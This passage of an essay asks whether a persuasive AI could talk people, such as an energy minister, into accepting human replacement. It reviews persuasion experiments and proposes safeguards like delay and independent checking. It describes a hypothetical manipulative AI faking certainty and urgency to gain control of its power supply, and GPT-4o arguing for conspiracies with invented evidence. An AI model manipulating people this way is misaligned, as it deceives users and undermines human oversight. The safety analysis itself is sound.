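Yielding to good arguments has a bad record too. A law student who had researched the history of eugenics commented on Alexander's essay that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic, who gave no reasons. The student thought Butler might just have been lucky. The episode shows that the people with the best arguments can be doing harm, though it doesn't prove that stubbornness is wise.

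The people the planter enslaved could also have given him better evidence than the abolitionist's speech, but he had a strong financial interest in not asking them what was wrong. Humans would have an interest in rejecting the case for replacement too, so we can't assume we are less biased than he was. But abolitionists asked the planter only to stop owning people, while accepting replacement would mean letting humanity die out so that happier beings could take its place.

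Still, the objection provides a fair test. A good rule for handling arguments should have allowed people to accept the case for abolition, and it should also keep a manipulative AI from persuading them.

### Checking, asking and waiting

One such rule is to check the premises without the speaker's help. Anyone who visited a plantation could see that enslaved people suffered and wanted to leave. The minister can ask engineers whether machines need the farmland, and she can ask people who don't know the argument's conclusion whether they accept its moral premises. Someone may agree that more happiness is always better, then want to take that back after learning that it commits them to accepting human extinction. This can be reasonable, because they may have been thinking only of ordinary cases when they agreed.

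Some premises can't be checked, because no instrument can test a moral claim and there is no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious. A superintelligence could also build an argument from statements that each pass inspection separately, and hide the mistake in how they fit together. Listeners in persuasion experiments have often missed an AI's false claims, and a mistake of this kind would be much harder to spot.

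The minister should also consult people whom the AI has not reached. The case against slavery came from Quakers, former slaves and many others, who had not all learned it from one speaker. A million people persuaded by one AI are much weaker evidence, like a million copies of the same newspaper. Even if they judged independently, their agreement might mean little. If ten experts heard the brilliant speaker from the earlier example and all ten were independently convinced, the minister's confidence should rise from 1% to only about 1.7%. Two independent experts convinced by the clumsy speaker would raise it to about 50%.

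Someone who cannot refute the AI's argument could consult people the AI has not reached, but explaining the argument to them exposes them to it. She could show different premises to different groups, or ask critics to summarise the case in their own words. But if the AI has tutored and advised everybody for twenty years, there may be nobody it has not reached.

The most useful rule is to delay decisions we can't undo. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that replacement could destroy things whose value we don't yet understand, and that humanity is still far less wise than it could become. A much wiser humanity could still choose to hand over to machines.

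A rough calculation shows how strong this reason can be. Suppose that machines could flourish for a billion years, so that waiting a thousand years would cost a millionth of the benefit if replacement is right. Suppose also that replacing ourselves wrongly would lose as much as replacing ourselves rightly would gain. The minister is 99% convinced, and she thinks that if there is a mistake, the wait has only a 1% chance of revealing it. The expected gain from catching the mistake is

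0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one ten-thousandth of what is at stake. That is about a hundred times the expected cost of waiting.

The result changes if waiting is dangerous. If there were a 1% chance that a disaster during the wait would destroy the machines' future along with ours, the expected loss from waiting would be about a hundred times the expected gain. A less convinced minister should still wait, even with that risk. If she thought it only 50% likely that the AI was right, and 50% likely that the wait would expose a mistake if there was one, the expected gain would be about fifty times the expected loss. An AI that wanted a quick decision would therefore have reason to insist both that its case was certain and that time was short. She should be especially careful to check with somebody else whether time really is short.

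The case for delay would not have justified keeping slavery. Every year of waiting kept people enslaved, and many died before they could be freed, a harm nobody could undo. Waiting to replace humanity does no such harm to machines we haven't built, and if we have built conscious ones, we can treat them well in the meantime. The anti-natalist case is harder, because if it were right, each year of waiting would bring more than a hundred million births that should not have happened. But couples who believe it can already choose to stay childless without anyone making that choice for everyone else.

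Waiting helps only if people can think for themselves while they wait. If the AI spent the thousand years talking to everybody, later generations might agree with it because they had heard it more often, without being any wiser than we are.

### What people would do

The minister might not follow any of this advice. McPherson cites Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett's work on the gambler's fallacy, such as the belief that a roulette wheel is due to land on black after a run of reds. Many people find this reasoning compelling, so they may accept a bad argument for it and remain unconvinced by a sound argument against it.

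People can also resist for poor reasons. Alexander thinks most people protect themselves by rejecting any belief that sounds weird, which in some circles would include the belief that astrology doesn't work. He has never heard a coherent reply to Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, but he has also never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly. He also speculates that some clever engineers become terrorists because they have never been fooled by an argument badly enough to become cautious. If he is right, someone who refuses to listen to the AI may hold out longer than someone who prides herself on following arguments wherever they lead.

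The minister may know all this about herself and still give way after a long night of argument. She would be safer if she arranged beforehand that giving the AI control of its own power supply would require a month's wait and the agreement of a second official who had never spoken to it.

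## Experiments on AI persuasion about policy and giving

Today's chatbots are far from superintelligent, but researchers can measure how well they persuade. In controlled experiments, AI systems have argued with thousands of people about policy, asked them for money and disputed their conspiracy theories. The results show how much one conversation can influence someone, why it does, and how much of the effect remains months later.

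### Against champions and canvassers

The hardest test so far of AI against human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers measured persuasion as the change in agreement beyond the control group's, in percentage points (pp).

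The researchers gave the humans a good chance of winning. One group was selected through a three-week tournament of 1,154 people. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They earned more the closer their results came to the AI's. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

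| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The AI moved people by about 13 points on average. In the first two experiments, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders, and none matched the AI's average. Among people who began opposed to the statement, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, against 24% to 34% after talking to humans. Switching sides can take only a small change in view, since someone can cross from mild opposition to mild support by moving ten points.

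The human persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to, and they could only type. An energy minister's brother, or a colleague of twenty years, might be much better at persuading her than a debating champion she has never met. The listeners had also signed up for paid online surveys, so the results are weak evidence about people who would refuse to talk to a persuasive machine.

### Getting people to give and to sign

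The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children, which the researchers chose because the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. Each listener received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after the conversation. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, a difference of 14.7 pence. The AI's listeners were more likely to donate than the canvassers' listeners, and those who donated gave more.

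This is real behaviour, but it was very easy for the listeners, who had only just received the pound, and hardly anyone objects to helping children. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation, whether it had been with the AI or with a canvasser.

Hackenburg and colleagues set the AI a slightly more demanding task, getting people to sign a real petition with their name and email address. AI conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while changes of opinion came mostly from people who didn't. Supplying facts about the issue is a good way to change opinions, but it produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment. The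 AI did best when it could mix techniques, such as helping someone plan the next step or asking for a small commitment before a larger one.

So the AI was partly getting people to do what they were already somewhat inclined to do. Few people are inclined to let humanity die out, which limits what this kind of persuasion could achieve with the general public. It might achieve more with people who already want machines to succeed us, especially if they have jobs, such as in a data centre, that let them act on that view.

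### Why the AI won

Conversations with the AI contained far more material. It answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. To see whether humans could catch up, the researchers brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked and read what the AI would have said in their place. Their results improved by one point, which could have been chance, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

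The researchers then made the AI write messages about as short as a debater's and wait about as long before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points. The AI presumably had the same knowledge and tact as before, but it had less room to use them. Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. Listeners thought the restricted AI's arguments were weaker and said they had learned less from it, and these ratings fell by almost twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

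The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI conversations, the number of such claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. The accuracy of a persuader's claims had almost no connection with whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up.

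More claims might persuade because each one adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one that matters to the listener, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations. If people are only impressed by the length of the list, they could learn to discount it, but it is harder to guard against an AI that keeps adding claims until it finds the one that matters most to the listener.

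*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports similar results from an earlier and larger set of experiments, with 76,977 people and 19 AI models. Instructing a model to concentrate on information made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But when Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same wording to tell models to concentrate on information, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, it made three models slightly more persuasive and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive.

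### Could an AI just keep adding claims?

Rough arithmetic suggests that even if claims persuade, an AI with unlimited patience could not wear everyone down by making more of them. The unrestricted AI made 37 claims to the restricted one's 12, which is about 1.6 doublings, and it moved people 4.2 points further, or about 2.6 points per doubling.

Someone who completely rejects a statement would have to move 50 points just to reach the middle of the scale. With 37 claims, the AI moved people 13.9 points in the first two experiments, so it would need about 36 more:

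36 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 14 doublings, and 37 × 2¹⁴ ≈ 600,000 claims.

At the pace of the experiments, making well over half a million claims would take about five months of talking day and night.

The 600,000 figure is a rough extrapolation, too uncertain to treat as a safety margin. It extends a curve thousands of times beyond the conversations that produced it, and it attributes the whole advantage to the claims, though longer and faster messages may account for part of it. The figure also depends heavily on the curve's shape. If every extra claim added as much as the last, a straight line through the same two results would reach 50 points after only about 250 claims. A logarithmic curve does fit the thirteen groups well, and it makes sense that the thirtieth reason to raise a tax should add less than the third.

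A superintelligence might also have methods that don't depend on volume. It could work out which single consideration would change a particular person's mind, or spend years earning their trust before raising the subject. Tailoring arguments to the listener has added little so far. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, personalisation increased the persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. But those models knew much less about each person than an AI could learn from ten years of their messages. They had only the person's view on the issue, the reasons for it and, in some versions, a few facts such as age and politics.

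### What remains months later

In September 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* followed up with participants from its first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

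The remaining 1.9 points are evidence that people weren't only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would keep that up for months. But an effect that shrinks by about six-sevenths in less than a year is a very poor basis for voluntary extinction.

Most of these people had only one conversation about each policy, then went back to their friends, newspapers and habits of thought. An AI that people consulted every day could return to the subject whenever their conviction weakened. The experiments didn't test whether this repetition would sustain or strengthen the effect, or instead bore people or make them suspicious.

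### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Many people have no strong opinion about a given policy, so it may not be surprising that a chatbot can shift their views. Conspiracy theories are a harder test because many believers have spent years defending them. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) describes the formerly prevailing view that people believe these theories because at some level they want to, so it should be virtually impossible to talk them out of it with facts.

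Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why, then had an AI argue against it. Belief started at about 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 and fell by 10.9 points in one experiment and 14.6 in another. It hardly changed among people who chatted about an unrelated topic. Most believers still believed the theory afterward, but less firmly. Of those who began above the midpoint, 16.5% ended below it in the first experiment and 23.1% in the second.

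The researchers then varied the conversation to see which features mattered. The AI did about as well when they told people beforehand that it would try to change their minds, and when they presented the exchange as a debate. A single written message, with no conversation, had roughly four-fifths of the effect. The effect was much weaker only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, which lowered belief by just 3.8 points.

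In one of these variations, the AI kept its messages short and made about a third fewer claims, but belief fell at least as far as before. This doesn't refute the explanation based on the number of claims, because at 2.6 points per doubling, a third fewer claims should shrink the drop in belief by only about 1.5 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven. But it does suggest that a few good facts can produce most of the effect.

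An AI arguing for replacement would have few facts to cite, because no known intelligent species has ever let machines replace it. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested AI persuasion under a similar shortage of facts. The AI argued against conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within days of each event. Very little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on questions and warnings against jumping to conclusions. Belief still fell by about 7 points in both cases, compared with people who chatted about something else. The effect was smaller than with older theories, but it shows that an AI can change people's beliefs without much evidence.

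An AI can be about as persuasive when it argues for a conspiracy theory as when it argues against one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. With its safeguards removed, OpenAI's GPT-4o raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version, which had its safeguards, promoted the theories almost as well. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI's arguments as stronger and came away trusting AI more than people who heard the case against.

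One participant in the study was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

Few people swung so far, but the corrections generally worked well. In the first experiment, the corrections left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the researchers gave the correction immediately afterwards and told people that the first AI had misled them. If one superintelligence supplied both the argument and the correction, nobody could rely on the second conversation.

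Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. The reduction is encouraging, but the AI could still pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them.

### Do more capable models persuade better?

If each generation of AI were much more persuasive than the last, a superintelligence might be able to persuade almost anyone. The clearest evidence on this comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which compared models trained with vastly different amounts of computing. On average, models trained with ten times as much computing were 1.59 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, a model trained with a million times as much would gain less than ten points.

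Even this modest trend is uncertain for the best models. It was clear when the researchers gave models of different sizes the same conversational training. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, ten times the computing power was associated with a gain of 0.32 points, and the true gain could easily be zero. One version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which was probably much larger. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an older version of GPT-4o that was thought to be the same size.

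What a model learns after its basic training seems to affect its persuasiveness more than its size does. The researchers trained a second system to predict which replies would change people's minds. They then had a small open model draft at least twelve replies at each turn and send the one that scored best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. So a developer could build a very persuasive system without having the most intelligent one, and an intelligent system that nobody had trained to persuade might be less persuasive than its other abilities suggest.

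Chen and colleagues see a closer link between persuasiveness and general ability. In two experiments with 19,145 Americans, they tested how well seven models could change people's views on the minimum wage and on college fees for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, conversations with AI raised support for lower fees by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. An earlier experiment with an older model had found no clear difference between AI and campaign material. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in ability have made models substantially more persuasive.

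That may be right, but a conversation of several turns and a video of at most a minute differ in more than who made them. The ranking of the models also fits poorly with their conclusion. xAI's Grok 4 was the least persuasive system overall, although they note that it scored about twice as high on a very hard general exam as an OpenAI model released three months earlier.

When Costello and colleagues repeated their conspiracy experiments with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16, all more than GPT-4o had. The comparison is rough because the groups of participants were different. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14 points when told to promote the theories, because it mostly argued against them. The danger from a persuasive AI depends on what it will argue for as well as how well it argues.

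These results suggest that more capable models are somewhat more persuasive, with large exceptions. They show no sudden jump to irresistible persuasion. But every system tested was well short of a superintelligence, so the results can't rule out that a much stronger system would find an approach none of these had tried.

### A belief your life depends on

None of these experiments tested whether an AI can get someone to permanently give up a belief their own life depends on. People who changed their minds about a policy kept the same rights and prospects, and the donors gave away at most a pound. The nearest case is the conspiracy believers who said their theory was very important to how they saw the world. In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, their belief fell by about 8 points in conversations that used evidence. That suggests important beliefs can weaken, but someone who abandons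 the belief that humanity should survive could lose everything, far more than the pride and few friends they might lose by abandoning a theory about the moon landing.

People seem to become more careful when a belief has consequences. Costello and colleagues asked some participants to write a social media post about the conspiracy theory and say how likely they were to share it. The models that raised private belief by 16 to 23 points had little effect on how many people were willing to post in favour of the theory. The researchers suggest people were protecting their reputations. Someone who won't publicly endorse a new belief online would presumably hesitate much longer before staying childless because of it. But an energy minister could act on such a belief by leaving the power on, without endorsing it publicly.

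In informal role-plays, people playing an AI have reportedly talked volunteers into things they had meant to refuse. But a few games without a control group can't show how often this would happen or whether anyone would give in if the danger were real. Researchers can't ethically run a conclusive experiment, because success would mean convincing a volunteer that their own survival didn't matter. They could approximate one by asking people to make a sacrifice they could later reverse, letting an AI argue for it over many months, and checking a few years later who had stuck with it.

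## Experiments on AI persuasion about right and wrong

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have tested whether a chatbot can shift people's judgements of right and wrong. Most people can change their minds about a tax without feeling that they have become a different sort of person, but accepting that one may kill an innocent man, or that humanity may end, seems to be a deeper change. These studies are therefore more relevant to human extinction than the policy experiments, but most are much smaller and leave more room for other explanations.

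### The trolley dilemmas

Many of these tests use two stories about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the *switch dilemma*, you can pull a switch to send the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person instead. In the *footbridge dilemma*, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, but most people would pull the switch and would not push the man. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, will usually accept both actions. A deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, may refuse to use the man's body to stop the trolley.

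In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. This was two weeks after its release, and it argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The researchers then showed Americans one of these answers before asking them to judge a dilemma of this kind. Whether most of them approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people depended on which answer they had read. The advice had almost the same effect when the researchers attributed it to a human moral adviser.

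Four in five participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Many of them must have been wrong, because the judgements participants said they would have made also leaned towards whatever advice they had read. The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The results describe only attentive readers in the few minutes after they read the advice.

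Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested whether ChatGPT could get people to reverse their judgements about the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley dilemma. They recruited 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83, who rated the sacrifice in each dilemma from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). At first, 65% approved of pulling the switch and 27% approved of pushing the man off the footbridge. Each person then watched a recording of ChatGPT generating an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again. After this, 32.31% reversed their judgement in the switch dilemma and 36.92% in the footbridge dilemma.

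A reversal here means crossing the middle of the scale, so moving from 3 to 4 counts. The chatbot always argued against the person's first answer, so most people heard a case against pulling the switch and a case for pushing the man. The percentages combine people who came to approve of a sacrifice with people who came to disapprove. In the footbridge case, at least 13 of the 95 people who had rejected pushing must have come to accept it, because 48 people reversed and only 35 had approved at the start. The switch results don't give a similar minimum, because all 42 people who reversed could have turned against pulling it.

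It is striking that a written argument led even 13 people to accept pushing a man to his death. Some may have changed their answer partly out of politeness, since the experimenter had reminded them of their first answer and asked them to read the opposing case aloud. The experiment had no comparison group that heard the same case from a human or simply thought about the dilemma again. People who found a judgement difficult were more likely to reverse it, which suggests that many of those who changed sides had been close to undecided. Participants' general trust in AI had no detectable effect on whether they changed their answer.

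Older people shifted their judgments further than younger people in the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, older people who reversed their judgment scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who kept it. But only 12% of the older group had ever used a chatbot like ChatGPT, so its novelty may have influenced their response.

### Advice with and without reasons

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people advice about everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others, and told them it came from either an AI or a human philosopher. Participants rated the human advisers as more trustworthy, but the advice influenced them just as much when they thought it came from an AI. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, likewise found that ChatGPT's advice influenced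 decisions about as much as expert advice did. These results don't tell us whether a good human arguer would have done better than the AI, because an AI wrote the advice under both labels in the Landes experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* made that comparison for policy questions by having real people argue, but nobody seems to have done the same for moral questions on a similar scale.

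Landes and colleagues also varied the reasons given with the advice. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, while obviously absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. The researchers conclude that people check whether each piece of advice seems good enough and, if it does, accept it. Accepting advice this way falls short of understanding an argument and being convinced by it. If people accepted human extinction this way, it would be hard to say that they had considered the case for it.

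However, they might not accept it in this spirit. "Give your partner the last slice of pizza" seems good enough to most people without any supporting reasons, but a recommendation as alarming as "Let humanity die out" would probably make them look much harder at the reasons, or stop listening.

### Five-minute chats about everyday wrongs

The most dramatic claim about lasting moral change comes from Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, and 47 of them answered a follow-up two weeks later. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance, or a man loudly telling his wife that her dinner tastes awful.

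After rating each act, the person talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the researchers had secretly told the chatbot to try to change the person's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, the chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. The table gives the average ratings of the 26 people who had conversations of every kind and came back for the follow-up.

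| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues describe these shifts with an *effect size* called Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The difference in height between men and women is roughly 2. The abstract reports values of 0.735 to 1.576 straight after the conversations and 1.038 to 2.069 two weeks later, and says that the effect grew stronger. (The results section gives the highest figure as 2.269.)

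These values sound enormous for five minutes' talk about a rude husband, but *d* depends heavily on which spread goes on the bottom of the fraction. The push for strictness raised ratings by 1.25 points. Dividing by the spread of the first ratings gives

1.25 ÷ 0.895 ≈ 1.4,

while a common alternative, which combines the spreads before and after, gives about 0.95. On the alternative formula, the effect two weeks later is also about 0.95, so it didn't grow at all. The researchers' own tests found no significant difference between the ratings just after the conversations and those two weeks later. On their overall measure, which combined both directions, *d* was only 0.181 at first and 0.413 at the follow-up.

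A sample of 26 is too small to measure the size of an effect precisely. As a rough guide, if so few people produce an estimate of *d* = 1, the true value could easily be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Small studies also tend to overestimate effects, because a modest effect reaches statistical significance in a small sample only when chance has made it look bigger. Even so, the shift towards strictness is large enough to make it believable that something happened.

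A more serious problem with the design is *regression to the mean*. People had 13 seconds to give each first rating, so some of the ratings were partly accidental. Someone who hurriedly gave an act a 3 would probably rate it a little higher next time, even without a conversation. The chatbot always argued against the first rating, so it pushed people in the direction they would have moved anyway.

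Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing the acts the chatbot had argued about with neutral-chat acts that started on the same side of the scale. Immediately after the conversations, only the ratings the chatbot had argued about had moved, which supports the short-term effect. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral group also fell, while those the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap the chatbot had opened was closing.

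The chatbot had much less influence on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers. A modest overall shift (*d* = 0.305) had disappeared two weeks later. Arguments for leniency never significantly reduced the punishments people chose, and arguments for strictness increased them only at the follow-up. The researchers point out that they had told the chatbot to change ratings of immorality, not punishment. Even so, people can apparently change their minds about how wrong something is and still want the same punishment for it.

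The paper also says that participants were unaware of the influence, because they found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing or likeable than the neutral one. This is weak evidence, since people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still find it no more convincing or likeable than a neutral one.

### Chatbots with a moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people reason about moral questions in general. They gave one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o deontological principles and another version utilitarian ones. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

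The researchers scored the answers with a method called *process dissociation*. In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone produces a better result overall, so the two outlooks conflict. In the other ten, a similar harm achieves too little to be worth it, so both outlooks reject it. The method gives each person two scores:

*U* = share of harms rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

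*D* = share rejected when the benefit is large ÷ (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten pointless harms and four of the ten beneficial ones has a utilitarian score *U* of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a deontological score *D* of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. A person can score high on both, as this one does, because someone who cares about results can also dislike harm.

Each chatbot moved people towards its own outlook. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call this a slight decay and a sign of deep internalisation. This description is too favourable, because the deontological difference had shrunk by about two-fifths. The people had also discussed the same dilemmas they later judged. Someone who remembered deciding that it was wrong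 to smother a crying baby, to take a typical dilemma, could repeat that answer without having changed her moral outlook.

The second study, with 274 Americans, tested for effects on real issues. After judging the dilemmas, either with a chatbot or alone, people rated 11 proposed policies on seven-point scales. Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological chatbot strengthened people's aversion to causing harm, which in turn made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies, by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points. The policies included freedom of choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists, which few people would support or oppose as a package. They suggest that people with stronger deontological inclinations become more reluctant to approve any change that might involve them in a wrong.

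These are indirect effects, which the researchers estimated from the chatbot's influence on moral inclinations and the link between those inclinations and policy views. They assigned people to chatbots at random, but they couldn't randomly assign how strongly each person objected to harm. Religious belief, for example, might make someone both refuse to push the man and oppose abortion, and the estimate could then include an influence the chatbot never had. People also rated the policies straight after the dilemmas, so it's unknown whether any effect lasted.

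The utilitarian chatbot is more relevant here, because the argument that better machines should replace us depends on adding up welfare. It made people more willing to accept harm for a greater good in stories, but the researchers found no significant indirect effect on their support for any of the 11 policies. They had expected this, since two people who both judge by results can still disagree about what the results of gun control would be. An AI that taught everyone to think like a utilitarian would still have to convince them that the machines would be conscious and happy. In most such dilemmas, the sacrifice also saves a larger number of humans, so people who accept it have not agreed to sacrifice all humans for machines.

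### Whether moral persuasion lasts longer

Moral effects seem to last longer than policy effects, perhaps mostly because of when researchers measured them. Lyu and Teng both measured moral effects after two weeks, whereas the longest policy follow-up came after five to ten months. In another policy experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. If that effect faded at a steady rate, about 60% to 67% would have remained after two weeks. Lyu's study found similar shares at two weeks, with 59% of the deontological difference and 74% of the utilitarian one remaining. Persuasion usually fades fastest at the start, so the moral effects may have lasted slightly better than policy effects would have, but the figures are too rough to show it.

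The comparison is harder because Teng and colleagues studied only 47 people. A sample that small can easily miss a moderate decline, so finding no significant fading doesn't show that nothing faded. They suggest that persuasion by AI may outlast ordinary social influence, citing earlier research in which conformity to other people's opinions disappeared within about three days. But they didn't test any human persuaders, and going along with a group is very different from discussing your reasons for five minutes.

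How researchers measure moral views probably matters too. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to write advice on three dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in a city where his partner doesn't want to live. After each one, participants filled in a different part of a questionnaire about their values, so they couldn't repeat earlier answers. Before writing about the second dilemma, most of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a comparison group read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend anything.

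The conversations still shifted people's priorities towards personal goals, such as success and independence, and away from their ties to others (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). The difference had almost disappeared by the end of the third dilemma, although the whole session typically took less than half an hour. This makes it more plausible that the repeated questions in the other studies helped their effects to last. The evidence isn't conclusive, because these chatbots weren't arguing for anything and people had no conclusion to remember.

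Changes in non-moral beliefs can also last. Landes and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which belief in conspiracy theories was still lower two months after a conversation with AI. A conspiracy believer who learns the innocent explanation for a famous photograph can remember it later. An AI trying to keep someone convinced about human extinction might therefore do better with a memorable fact, if it could find one, than with a moral principle.

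### Values people refuse to trade

Nearly all of these experiments used questions on which people change their minds easily. Teng and colleagues chose acts that an earlier group had rated near the middle of the scale. But many people hold some values as *sacred*, or *protected*, meaning they won't trade them for any amount of anything else. A mother who won't sell her child for a thousand pounds would refuse a larger sum too. If people regard the survival of humanity in this way, we may learn little from the results for rude husbands and favoured relatives about how they would respond to arguments for extinction or replacement.

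Lyu and colleagues review reasons to expect such resistance. People tie moral principles closely to their identity, often reach moral judgements through feeling rather than argument, and become defensive when they suspect a persuader of having a hidden motive. Ikeda also found that decisions based on negative emotions were harder to influence. The footbridge results suggest otherwise, because people find pushing the man repugnant, yet participants reversed that judgement about as often as their judgement about the switch. But participants didn't actually have to push anyone, and repugnance at an act in a story may be much weaker than attachment to one's own children and their future.

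Chatbots may have an advantage because people tend to see them as having no motives of their own. An AI arguing that machines should replace humans would probably lose that advantage, since it would have an obvious interest. It would also be asking people to trade human survival for a larger total of happiness, and people who hold a value sacred refuse that kind of trade. It might have more success by denying that there was any trade, for instance by saying that the machines are our children and that humanity will live on in them.

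No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI can shift a sacred value or get people to accept human extinction or replacement. Researchers could run a first version now that measures people's attitudes but not whether they would act on them. They would first ask participants how acceptable they found a voluntary end to humanity, replacement by machines and gradual upgrading, and whether any benefit could justify each one. Some participants would then talk to an AI arguing for one of these outcomes, and others to an AI arguing against it. A third group would hear a skilled human argue for one of the outcomes, and a fourth would discuss something unrelated. The researchers would choose the side at random, without looking at anyone's first answer, so that they didn't mistake regression to the mean for persuasion.

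The study would need far more than 53 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each. For a small effect of 0.2, that is

16 ÷ 0.04 = 400

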